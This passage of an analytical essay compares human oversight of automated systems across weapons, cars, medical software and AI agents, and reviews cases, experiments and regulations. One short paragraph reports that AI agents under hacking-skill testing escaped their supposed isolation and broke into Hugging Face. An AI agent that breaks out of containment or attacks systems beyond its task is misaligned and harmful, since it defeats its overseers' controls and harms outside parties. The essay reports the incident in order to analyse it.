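On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in his book *Army of None* that a Patriot computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officers in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. They did not understand that their order would launch the missiles, because the system was set to fire automatically.

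Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, call the two accidents a cascade of human and machine failures and partly blame an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. If an army trains its crews to trust the machine, a crew that trusts it too much may be following its training. Telling individual soldiers about automation bias would then help little.

### Twenty seconds for each target

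In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines that the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. The magazines reported that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

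The Israeli army denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think that reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to how much certainty its commanders demanded. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records of who reviewed each target and for how long.

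Campaigners warn that operators may come to approve such recommendations automatically, as the Romanian outlet Prompt Media (2026) reports in its coverage of the UN talks.

If the magazines were right, the check was almost useless even when an officer carried it out perfectly. Checking whether a target was a woman would not reveal that the software had mistaken a male teacher for a fighter. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 names would have meant about 3,700 such mistakes.

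A lack of staff would not have been a good excuse either. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each, which is a month's work for some 70 officers. A large army could find that many, so it would have been choosing speed over care. And if Kahn and colleagues are right, the important choice was the level of certainty, which commanders set before any reviewer saw a name.

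Militaries are increasingly tempted to choose speed. The Maven Smart System is American software that gathers intelligence and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Some of the saving probably comes from cutting clerical work, which does no harm. But if 20 people handle the targets that 2,000 once did, each has far more to check.

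### Experiments with wrong advice

Accidents show that human supervision can fail, but not how often, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew corrected its computer without incident. Experiments can measure how often supervision fails, but they are less realistic.

Horowitz and Kahn showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own military or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

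People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it is a better measure of how much people relied on the advice than of how often the advice misled them.

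Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier trials, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all of these trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed it.

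This result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test in 2025 rather than 2022. They also took it in quiet conditions, for course credit. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which may be the greater danger when a machine is usually right.

Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis apparently includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Keeping a right answer in those rounds does not show distrust of the AI. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should have been about 519 trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

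### When a person makes the machine worse

Researchers have also studied the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis*, an automated update by the same team, adds newer studies. Both measure the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores usually vary.

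| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) mean that a typical person with AI scored higher than about 70% of people without it. But a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

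Results vary widely around the average. MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work, explains that combinations of people and AI tend to succeed when the people are better than the AI at the task. Such people are presumably better at telling when to trust it. This is a problem for human oversight, because people usually hand a job to a machine when the machine is better at it.

A little algebra shows when a reviewer helps. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

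*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a person catches a share *c* of its mistakes but also rejects a share *w* of its correct decisions. The person lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. For example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. An officer catches 30 of the 50 but also rejects 5% of the 950 correct ones, or about 48. With the 20 she missed, there are now about 68 mistakes instead of 50, so by the usual measure she has made the system worse.

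But she has also reduced the number of wrongful strikes from 50 to 20. In the other 48 mistakes, the army did not attack a lawful target, which it can often attack later. Someone who thinks killing a civilian is much worse than missing a fighter should want her there. The experiments mostly measure accuracy, so they are weak evidence against a human veto over strikes.

They are better evidence against a veto in missile defence, where a crew that wrongly holds its fire may lose the ship. A driver who brakes hard for no reason may also cause a crash, but it is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian. How useful a supervisor is depends on how much harm results when she wrongly overrides the machine.

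### Two arrangements that worked

The best-known case of a person correcting a machine when the stakes were high is from 1983, when Stanislav Petrov rejected a Soviet missile warning. The satellites had reported one American missile and then four more, and he had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. He also expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently misled the satellites.

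Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and the Soviet leaders might then have waited for better evidence. The case shows how a person can catch a false alarm, but not that people reliably do, or that a war would have followed if Petrov had not. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had evidence from outside the system that was raising the alarm.

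Waymo's remote workers advise its robotaxis but do not normally steer them. If a removal van is blocking a street, for example, the car stops and sends a worker its camera views with a question, such as whether it may go around. The worker answers or suggests a path, and the car does the driving. Waymo says the car can reject a suggestion that its sensors show to be unsafe.

The car has to avoid a cyclist by itself, because no remote worker could react quickly enough. The worker helps with odd situations that a person understands more easily than software does. If she takes 30 seconds to reply, the delay makes the passenger late and may annoy the driver behind. The low crash rates of Waymo's cars suggest that the arrangement as a whole is safe, although they do not show how good the workers' advice is. But the San Francisco power cut showed that the arrangement works only while few cars need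 help at once.

### When control is real

The cases differ in whether the person had enough time, information that did not come from the machine, freedom to refuse, and a manageable workload.

| Person | Time | Independent information | Freedom to refuse | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator | 2 to 4 seconds if watching | The view of the road | Full | Long, dull and done alone |
| Patriot crew, 23 March | About a minute | Very little | Could hold fire, at risk to themselves | One aircraft to judge |
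| Lavender reviewer, if the magazines are right | About 20 seconds | Very little | Unclear | Thousands of names |
| Petrov | A few minutes | Radar, and knowledge of how an attack would look | Could report a false alarm | One alarm |
| Robotaxi's remote worker | As long as the car can safely wait | Her own reading of the camera views | Full | Light, until many cars ask at once |

The person needs all four. Uber's operator had a clear view and a brake pedal, but she had stopped watching the road. The Patriot crew were alert and had time to think, but their information was unreliable. A person could also have all four and still judge badly.

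A driver supervising an assistance system can see the road for herself, so she doesn't depend on the system for information, and she can brake at any time. But she has almost nothing to do for hours and then perhaps two seconds to react. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of Level 2 cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. It has asked manufacturers to detect more reliably whether the driver is paying attention.

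A camera that detects when the driver looks away should help, and it would probably have detected that Uber's operator was looking away. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Carmakers do better when the car can handle emergencies without the driver, either by braking automatically or by being able to stop safely on its own. By this reasoning, a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel can be safer than a Level 2 car with a bored driver, provided the Level 4 car can handle its operating conditions.

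An officer who approves strikes often has enough time to check a target but lacks independent information about it. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, she has plenty of time unless her commander limits it. But if the software shows her a name, a score and a photograph that it selected, she is mostly checking the software against itself. She needs a separate source, such as live video or an analyst who has not seen the score. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best remedies for automation bias make people verify the machine's output independently. An army could also have her record her own judgment before she sees the software's.

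An officer who must approve strikes recommended by software may be free to refuse only in theory. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described the difficulty in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), saying, "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." If the officer approves a strike on an innocent man, she can say that the software recommended it, but if she spares a man who kills three soldiers the next day, she has nobody to share the blame with. An army that wants officers to be willing to refuse has to protect those who do so in good faith.

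It also has to limit the number of decisions. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each target can review 24 in an eight-hour shift. If her commander expects 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, however well trained she is.

An army could test whether its officers catch the software's mistakes. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. During exercises, an army could add false targets to the ones its software proposes and count how many the officers reject. If the officers approve nearly all of them, requiring their approval does little to prevent mistakes. The test would be cheap, and an army could publish the results without revealing how its software works.

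Fast weapons such as the Phalanx fire too quickly for anyone to check each shot, so people have to exercise control earlier, when they decide where the weapon may fire and at what. A sailor with a stop button can still help if she sees an airliner approaching before the gun opens fire.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

A supervisor who cannot prevent a mistake may still be useful to her employer because she can be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

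Ito applied the idea to cars in 2018. He said nobody could keep paying attention to a self-driving car on a boring road, but the person behind the wheel is still responsible. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator and not Uber, which partly fits this pattern. She chose to watch television at work, and a court could fairly hold that against her. But Uber chose to have one operator, to hold back the brakes without warning her and not to watch the recordings, and her guilty plea did not correct those choices.

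The same could happen to an officer who approves strikes. Tracing requires that someone who understands the system can answer for what it does. If the officer had only 20 seconds and a photograph, she did not understand enough to answer for the death, even though her name is on the approval. The commander who set the pace did understand enough, and so did whoever decided that a photograph was sufficient. Investigators who start with the officer should therefore also find out who decided how long she had to approve the strike.

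## How the criteria sort cases between the car and the weapon

A person would have less than a second to check an automatic emergency brake's decision before a crash. Engineers let these brakes act alone, and hardly anyone objects. Other machines do slower work, such as examining eyes or renewing prescriptions. A person would have time to check their results, but a company would like to do without the check. These cases test the seven criteria well because most people have not already made up their minds about them.

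### Machines that take over in an emergency

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to scan the road ahead. If a crash is imminent and the driver does not respond, the software applies the brakes, usually after a warning (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, reported on a study that linked carmakers' equipment records to police reports of 21.2 million crashes. In the study, cars with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often.

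People outside cars gain less. In the same study, cars that could brake for pedestrians had only 9% fewer frontal crashes with people not in vehicles. IIHS had earlier found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes but warned that the systems work less well at night, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

The brakes also sometimes engage for no reason. Truck drivers have complained that the shadow of an overpass can trigger the brakes, and NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints about one make of truck, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane, where a driver behind might not be able to stop in time.

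Fighter jets have a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Pilots who black out in a hard turn or become disoriented can fly an undamaged jet into the ground. Such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The software predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. At the last instant before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents, in a count now several years old, including a student who lost consciousness during training.

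FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists, in order of priority, the three rules engineers gave the system. It must not make the situation worse, must not interfere unless a crash is imminent, and must avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground is the system's only job, yet it ranks last. Under the first rule, the software does nothing when its sensor data may be unreliable, which leaves the pilot no worse off than in an older jet. The second rule matters because a pilot would switch off a system that kept interrupting her for no reason.

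Pilots did not welcome Auto GCAS at first. Niedober et al. (2014) chose it for a case study partly because it "autonomously and aggressively" takes control from the user. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, records that the test team initially insisted on pilots having final authority over their aircraft, so it let them override the system at any time. Extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots changed the team's attitude. The system still has an override, but it doesn't wait for permission to act, because the pilot may be unconscious.

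### Guns that shoot at missiles

A ship's gun such as the Phalanx also acts in an emergency, but by destroying something. Its radar tracks whatever approaches the ship, and its software works out from the object's speed and course whether it is a threat. Once the crew has switched the gun to automatic, it fires by itself, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds.

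The Phalanx gun can hit the wrong target. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips as a decoy for an incoming missile. A Phalanx on a nearby American frigate fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds struck the Missouri. In 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

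### Software that does a doctor's work

In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and a patient can lose her sight before she notices anything wrong. In 2018 the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, authorised software called IDx-DR to screen for it. A clinic uploads photographs of the patient's eyes, and the software either refers her to a specialist or advises another screening in 12 months, without needing a doctor to interpret the images, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

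*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* tested the software on 900 patients. It detected 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Out of 1,000 similar patients, about 238 would have more than mild disease. The software would miss about 30 of them and send about 71 of the others to a specialist unnecessarily.

Even this record depends on the medical standard used to score it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a separate study of Dutch patients in which the software detected 91% of cases by one standard and 68% by another. But many patients would otherwise get no examination, and for them a test that misses one case in eight is a large improvement. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which such software raised the share of young diabetics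 who completed their screening to 100%.

Utah has gone further and is testing software that renews prescriptions. Doctronic's program asks the patient about side effects, checks for drug interactions, and recommends a renewal or sends the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the state's plan to reduce supervision in three phases. A doctor approves every renewal beforehand in the first phase, reviews renewals soon afterwards in the second, and checks a random sample in the third. The pilot was still in the first phase in October 2026, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

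Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors therefore questioned about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests, and in those cases a second doctor usually agreed with the program. However, the doctors worked for Doctronic, and their agreement does not show that patients stayed healthy. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

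A newer Utah pilot lets an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 weekly after the app sends them, and then check at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app can move to a new phase only if it agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a patient who should not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

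The second condition is less strict than it sounds. By the rule of 3/*n*, no misses among 100 such patients would show only that the true miss rate is probably below 3%. Most of the first 100 patients will be suitable for the drug, so there may be only a handful of cases the app could miss. That may be enough evidence for a cream whose usual side effect is dry skin, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

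### Police robots, nuclear launch and AI agents

In July 2016 police in Dallas cornered a gunman who had killed five officers. They attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him by remote control and killed him with the blast. An officer made every decision, so the robot was no more autonomous than a piloted drone. An armed police robot that chose when to fire would be harder to justify than a soldier's weapon in one respect, because a soldier may shoot an enemy who poses no immediate danger, whereas police may generally kill only to stop a serious threat to someone's life. A threat to the robot alone would not meet that standard.

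In a nuclear launch decision, satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, officers judge whether an alarm is real, and a leader decides whether to fire back. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Software could make the final decision faster than a leader could, or make it after the leader was dead. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders, though the system reportedly still relied on a few officers in a bunker.

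An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code and using websites. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

### The cases compared

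The table assumes that each machine acts without a person's approval, even where people still approve its actions today.

| Case | Purpose | Measured performance | Predictability | Consent and benefit | Answerability | Reversibility | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Prevent a crash | Good, weaker for pedestrians | Fair, worse at night | Nearly everyone gains | Driver and carmaker | Driver can usually drive on | Shared faults, mostly mild |
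| Auto GCAS | Save the pilot | Very good | High | Pilot gains | Air force and makers | Pilot takes over again | Small |
| Ship's gun | Destroy missiles | Testable at sea | High in open water | Crew gains, other aircraft may not | Captain | None after firing | Small |
| Eye screening | Find disease | Good in trials | High | Patient agrees and gains | Manufacturer | Next screening may catch a miss | Shared faults, slow harm |
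| Prescription renewal | Continue treatment | Promising but early | Fair | Patient agrees, benefit unproven | Unclear | Depends on the drug | Shared faults, slow harm |
| Armed police robot | Stop a suspect, perhaps fatally | No useful record | Low | Suspect loses, bystanders may gain | Unclear | None if it kills | Small so far |
| Nuclear launch | Deter, or kill millions | No record possible | Unknown | Nobody exposed agreed | Perhaps nobody left alive | None | Extreme |
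| AI agents on a network | Depends on the task | Uneven | Low | Outsiders neither agree nor gain | Disputed | Partial | Very large |

Answerability is difficult for prescriptions because Utah's rules leave a clinician's name on each acne prescription, although no person writes it. According to Holland & Knight, the agreements do not protect the company or its clinicians from lawsuits, so an injured patient could sue them. But a doctor who sees one prescription in ten could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors in the nine she did not see. Eye screening offers a better model because the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional".

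The nuclear cell for performance is empty because no country could test an automated launch system for long enough, and because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to show how the software would respond. A country could disconnect the software from the missiles and count how often it would have launched them by mistake. But it would need 3,000 years without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below once in 1,000 years. Twenty years without a mistake would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below about 15% a year.

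An AI agent's purpose is a poor guide to what it will do. A rule based only on purpose would have approved OpenAI's test of its agents' abilities, since measuring abilities is harmless in itself, but the test led to a break-in at Hugging Face.

### Who agreed to the risk and who gains

Passengers in a driverless car have agreed to its risks. Pedestrians have not, but they also benefit if the car is less likely to hit them than a human driver would be, and everyone near the car becomes safer as engineers improve it. An enemy soldier has not agreed to the risk from an autonomous weapon and gains nothing from it, and he is more likely to be killed as engineers improve it.

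Consent and benefit do not always go together. An unconscious pilot cannot consent, but she gains more from Auto GCAS than anyone, and she can accept it before she takes off. A patient can agree to use an acne app and gain little from it. Her consent also means less if she had no real alternative. By HealthDay's figures, the app costs about $5 a month and a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300, so some patients will choose the app because it is all they can afford. Utah requires that Doctronic's patients always be able to ask for a doctor's review, which makes their consent more meaningful.

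Nobody can ask every pedestrian, so a city has to decide on their behalf. This is a weaker form of consent, but it still gives the people who might be harmed some say. In late 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision within days after protests. Civilians living under another country's air strikes have no such say, and they gain from a more accurate weapon only if the strike would have happened anyway.

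However, consent cannot always be necessary. A ship's captain under missile attack does not need the attacker's consent to defend her ship, because he created the danger. A soldier in an invading army has arguably also lost his claim to be consulted. This is plausible for a volunteer who knows what he is doing but much less so for a frightened conscript, and a weapon cannot distinguish between them. The criterion is therefore most useful for protecting people who pose no threat, including pedestrians, civilians and the customers of a company hacked by someone else's agents.

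### Whether anyone can stop it or undo it

Reversibility covers both the chance to stop an action before it does harm and the chance to repair the harm afterwards. An eye clinic has both, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears is due for another screening in a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the later screening to help. A prescription renewal lasts at most 90 days, and a pharmacist can question it before handing over the pills. If an agent damages a company's systems, the company can restore its files from a backup, but it cannot undo the theft of a password.

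Emergency braking and the ship's gun leave no time to stop the machine, so what matters is how bad each of its possible mistakes would be. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm if the machine wrongly does nothing, and *F* the harm if it acts on a false alarm. Acting causes less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

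Suppose a ship has 300 people aboard and an unidentified object is flying straight at it. In empty ocean, a false alarm only wastes some ammunition, so *F* is close to zero and the gun should fire even on weak evidence. Near an air route, the object could be an airliner with 200 people aboard. The threshold is then 200/(200 + 300), or 40%, so the captain should hold fire if she thinks an attack is less likely than that. A crew can therefore reasonably leave the same gun on automatic in empty ocean but not near an air route.

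This calculation counts all deaths equally and depends on knowing *p*, which a captain may not know. Still, it shows why nuclear launch is such a bad candidate for automation. Firing on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A country with submarines that can survive an attack and retaliate later has much less to lose by waiting, so firing at once would be justified only if the alarm was almost certainly real. A country whose missiles would all be destroyed on the ground has more to lose by waiting, and that is the strongest reason its generals could give for speed, but it would be safer for them to hide some of the missiles.

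### Why one criterion is not enough

A rule that humans must control everything military would forbid Auto GCAS. An air force that followed it would let an unconscious pilot die rather than let her jet take over. Limiting the rule to the use of force would allow Auto GCAS but still forbid the ship's gun. Allowing the gun too would require an exception for machines that shoot only at missiles, and perhaps another for the airliner. The rule would then also depend on purpose, predictability and reversibility.

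A rule that humans must control anything that can kill would forbid automatic emergency braking, because a car that stops without warning can cause a fatal crash. A driver who had to approve the braking might need three seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 40 metres, and pedestrians would die because of the delay. The rule would also forbid an AI from renewing a prescription for blood pressure pills on its own, because the wrong pills can kill.

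A third rule, "Allow whatever is safer on average", works well for the brakes. It cannot be applied to nuclear launch, where no average exists. It also does not account for who bears the harm. Suppose armed robots reduced the number of people killed in police operations from ten a year to eight, but the eight included three people who would have surrendered to an officer. Those three would have a serious complaint, even though fewer people died overall.

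Reversibility and consent can help determine how much evidence to demand, though no formula combines the seven criteria into a score. If patients choose the machine and doctors can correct its mistakes, a state can reasonably learn by introducing it in stages, as Utah is doing. If a mistake would kill someone who never agreed to the risk, the evidence has to come before the machine is used. Emergency braking met that standard for rear-end crashes, and it gave carmakers years of experience before anyone removed the driver.

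### The same parts in both machines

The car and the weapon share too many parts for a ban on the technology, so each use has to be judged, even though a ban would be simpler. Driverless cars partly grew out of military research. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015, and the Pentagon's research agency held races for driverless vehicles to speed up the work. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that won in 2005, later started the Google project that became Waymo. Drivers and missiles both navigate by GPS, which the American military runs.

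The same software can also be used to kill people or to spare them. Defense One notes that the Tomahawk cruise missile has long guided itself at the end of its flight by comparing camera images with stored pictures. It suggests that modern image recognition could let such a missile call off an attack if it detected children near the target. A program that recognises children could therefore brake a car or abort a missile attack, but someone who wanted to harm children could also use it to target them.

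In Mind Matters' *Why we can't just ban killer robots*, the engineer Robert Marks makes a similar point about underwater vehicles. They have to act alone much of the time because radio hardly works under water. Oil companies use them to inspect pipelines, and navies use them to find mines, but a smuggler could load one with drugs and a government could arm one with a nuclear warhead. A ban on self-steering underwater vehicles would stop the pipeline inspections as well as the nuclear weapons.

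Surber (2018) describes AI in *Artificial Intelligence* as a "formless capacity" that people embed in software and hardware. She warns that autonomous technology can endanger society even when nobody has made it a weapon, for instance by producing disinformation at scale. A rule that applied only to weapons would not cover that danger, and it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

A workable rule therefore has to restrict uses. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because they cannot easily see what a drone's software will do and its owner can change the software overnight. Regulating how parts are combined is easier than regulating the parts. Carmakers need software that detects people, and mining companies need detonators, but neither has a reason to let the software set off the detonator. A government could ban companies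 from selling that combination without restricting either industry.

### Cases that stay disputed

Hardly anyone disputes that a car should brake by itself, but people disagree about how well it must do so before the law requires it. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires the system in all new light vehicles in the United States, with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed waiting until 2031 because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a safety group said the delay would endanger road users, and found it odd when the government was hurrying driverless cars onto the road with the same kind of braking. NHTSA and the safety group disagree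 about measured performance, which further testing could settle.

Doctors and officials in Utah are further apart. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients whose prescriptions are renewed without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused because a doctor was still checking every case. Part of this dispute is also about performance, and some board members might change their minds if the software's patients did as well as other patients over several years. Others may disagree with the state about answerability, because they think a licensed person should answer for each decision whatever the results.

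People disagree about police robots over purpose and consent. Those most concerned about the hostage will accept a robot that shoots accurately, but others will want an officer to give the suspect every chance to surrender. Remote control meets much of both demands because it keeps the officer out of danger and lets her decide whether to shoot. Supporters of an autonomous version would have to describe an emergency in which remote control fails and people would die if the police waited.

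The parties to the nuclear launch debate disagree mainly about reversibility. Those who favour a faster response fear losing the ability to retaliate, while their opponents fear a launch that nobody can recall. Autonomous ship's guns cause little controversy as long as they fire only at missiles. Even Walsh, who wants a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, accepts one such gun, the Phalanx. That agreement would weaken if navies routinely let these guns fire by themselves at small boats with people in them.

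AI agents are the least settled case, because the same agent can book a flight and probe a stranger's network. A company that sells agents can point out that most tasks are harmless and that a person can reverse many mistakes. Critics can still object to the scale, since a rare fault matters much more when a thousand copies are running at once. Limiting what each agent can reach would partly answer that objection. An agent that books flights needs a browser and a payment limit, but not a tool that scans other people's servers.

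## Where governments, armed forces and companies have drawn the line

A company can limit what its own AI agents can access, but only a government can set rules for every carmaker or army. Governments have written detailed rules for driverless cars and much looser ones for weapons that select their own targets. The rules seldom include the moral reasoning behind them, but each relies on some of the seven criteria.

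### Rules for cars

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment that took effect in 2022, an automated system can meet that requirement if it complies with national law.

The technical rules come from a UN forum in Geneva where governments agree on vehicle standards. Its first binding regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157, took effect in 2021. It covers Level 3 cars on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The speed limit for automated driving was 60 kilometres per hour at first and rose to 130 in 2023. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed longer than that, so the car has to be able to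 stop safely without the driver's help.

When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation requires an automated car to avoid any crash that a hypothetical attentive driver could have avoided. This driver is assumed to take 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The test is stricter than beating the average driver, because the hypothetical driver is never drunk or looking at a phone. The car must also record when the system was on and when it signalled the human to take over, so that investigators can find out whether the person or the system was driving. The regulation relies on performance, a predictable setting and accountability.

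In January 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation that also covers cars with nobody at the wheel, and sent it to the forum for a vote planned for June. A company would have to show that its cars are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, a standard similar to the one in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Inspectors would audit how the company manages safety, examine its evidence and test the cars. The company would also have to report on how the cars perform after they go on sale.

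In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA can investigate a model and demand a recall if it is dangerous. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none covers how well a car drives itself, so a robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet them. A vehicle without those controls may need an exemption, and a manufacturer can normally sell only 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. In 2025 the Department of Transportation began rewriting standards for equipment such as gear levers and windscreen wipers, which assume that a person is driving. The states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, which is why California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways.

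The UN approach requires evidence before a car is sold, while the American one relies on a company's ability to correct a whole fleet after somebody finds a fault. Recalls would be a poor safeguard against a fault that killed somebody the first time it appeared. Neither approach requires a person to watch a Level 4 car.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general rule about which AI may act alone. It classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who receives welfare benefits or helping a court interpret the law. Once the rules for these systems apply, people must be able to oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency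 to rely too much on a system's output. If a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties depend on someone being answerable for a decision and on the decision being reversible. They suit a welfare office, where a clerk can read the file before stopping a payment, but they would make little sense for emergency braking. The Act does not apply them there, because vehicles fall under a separate EU law on vehicle approval. Officials only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for cars.

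The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reasons given in its preamble are that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The best-known law on human oversight of AI therefore does not directly cover driverless cars or autonomous weapons. Another detailed set of rules covers the cars, but states are still arguing about how the international law cited in the preamble applies to autonomous weapons.

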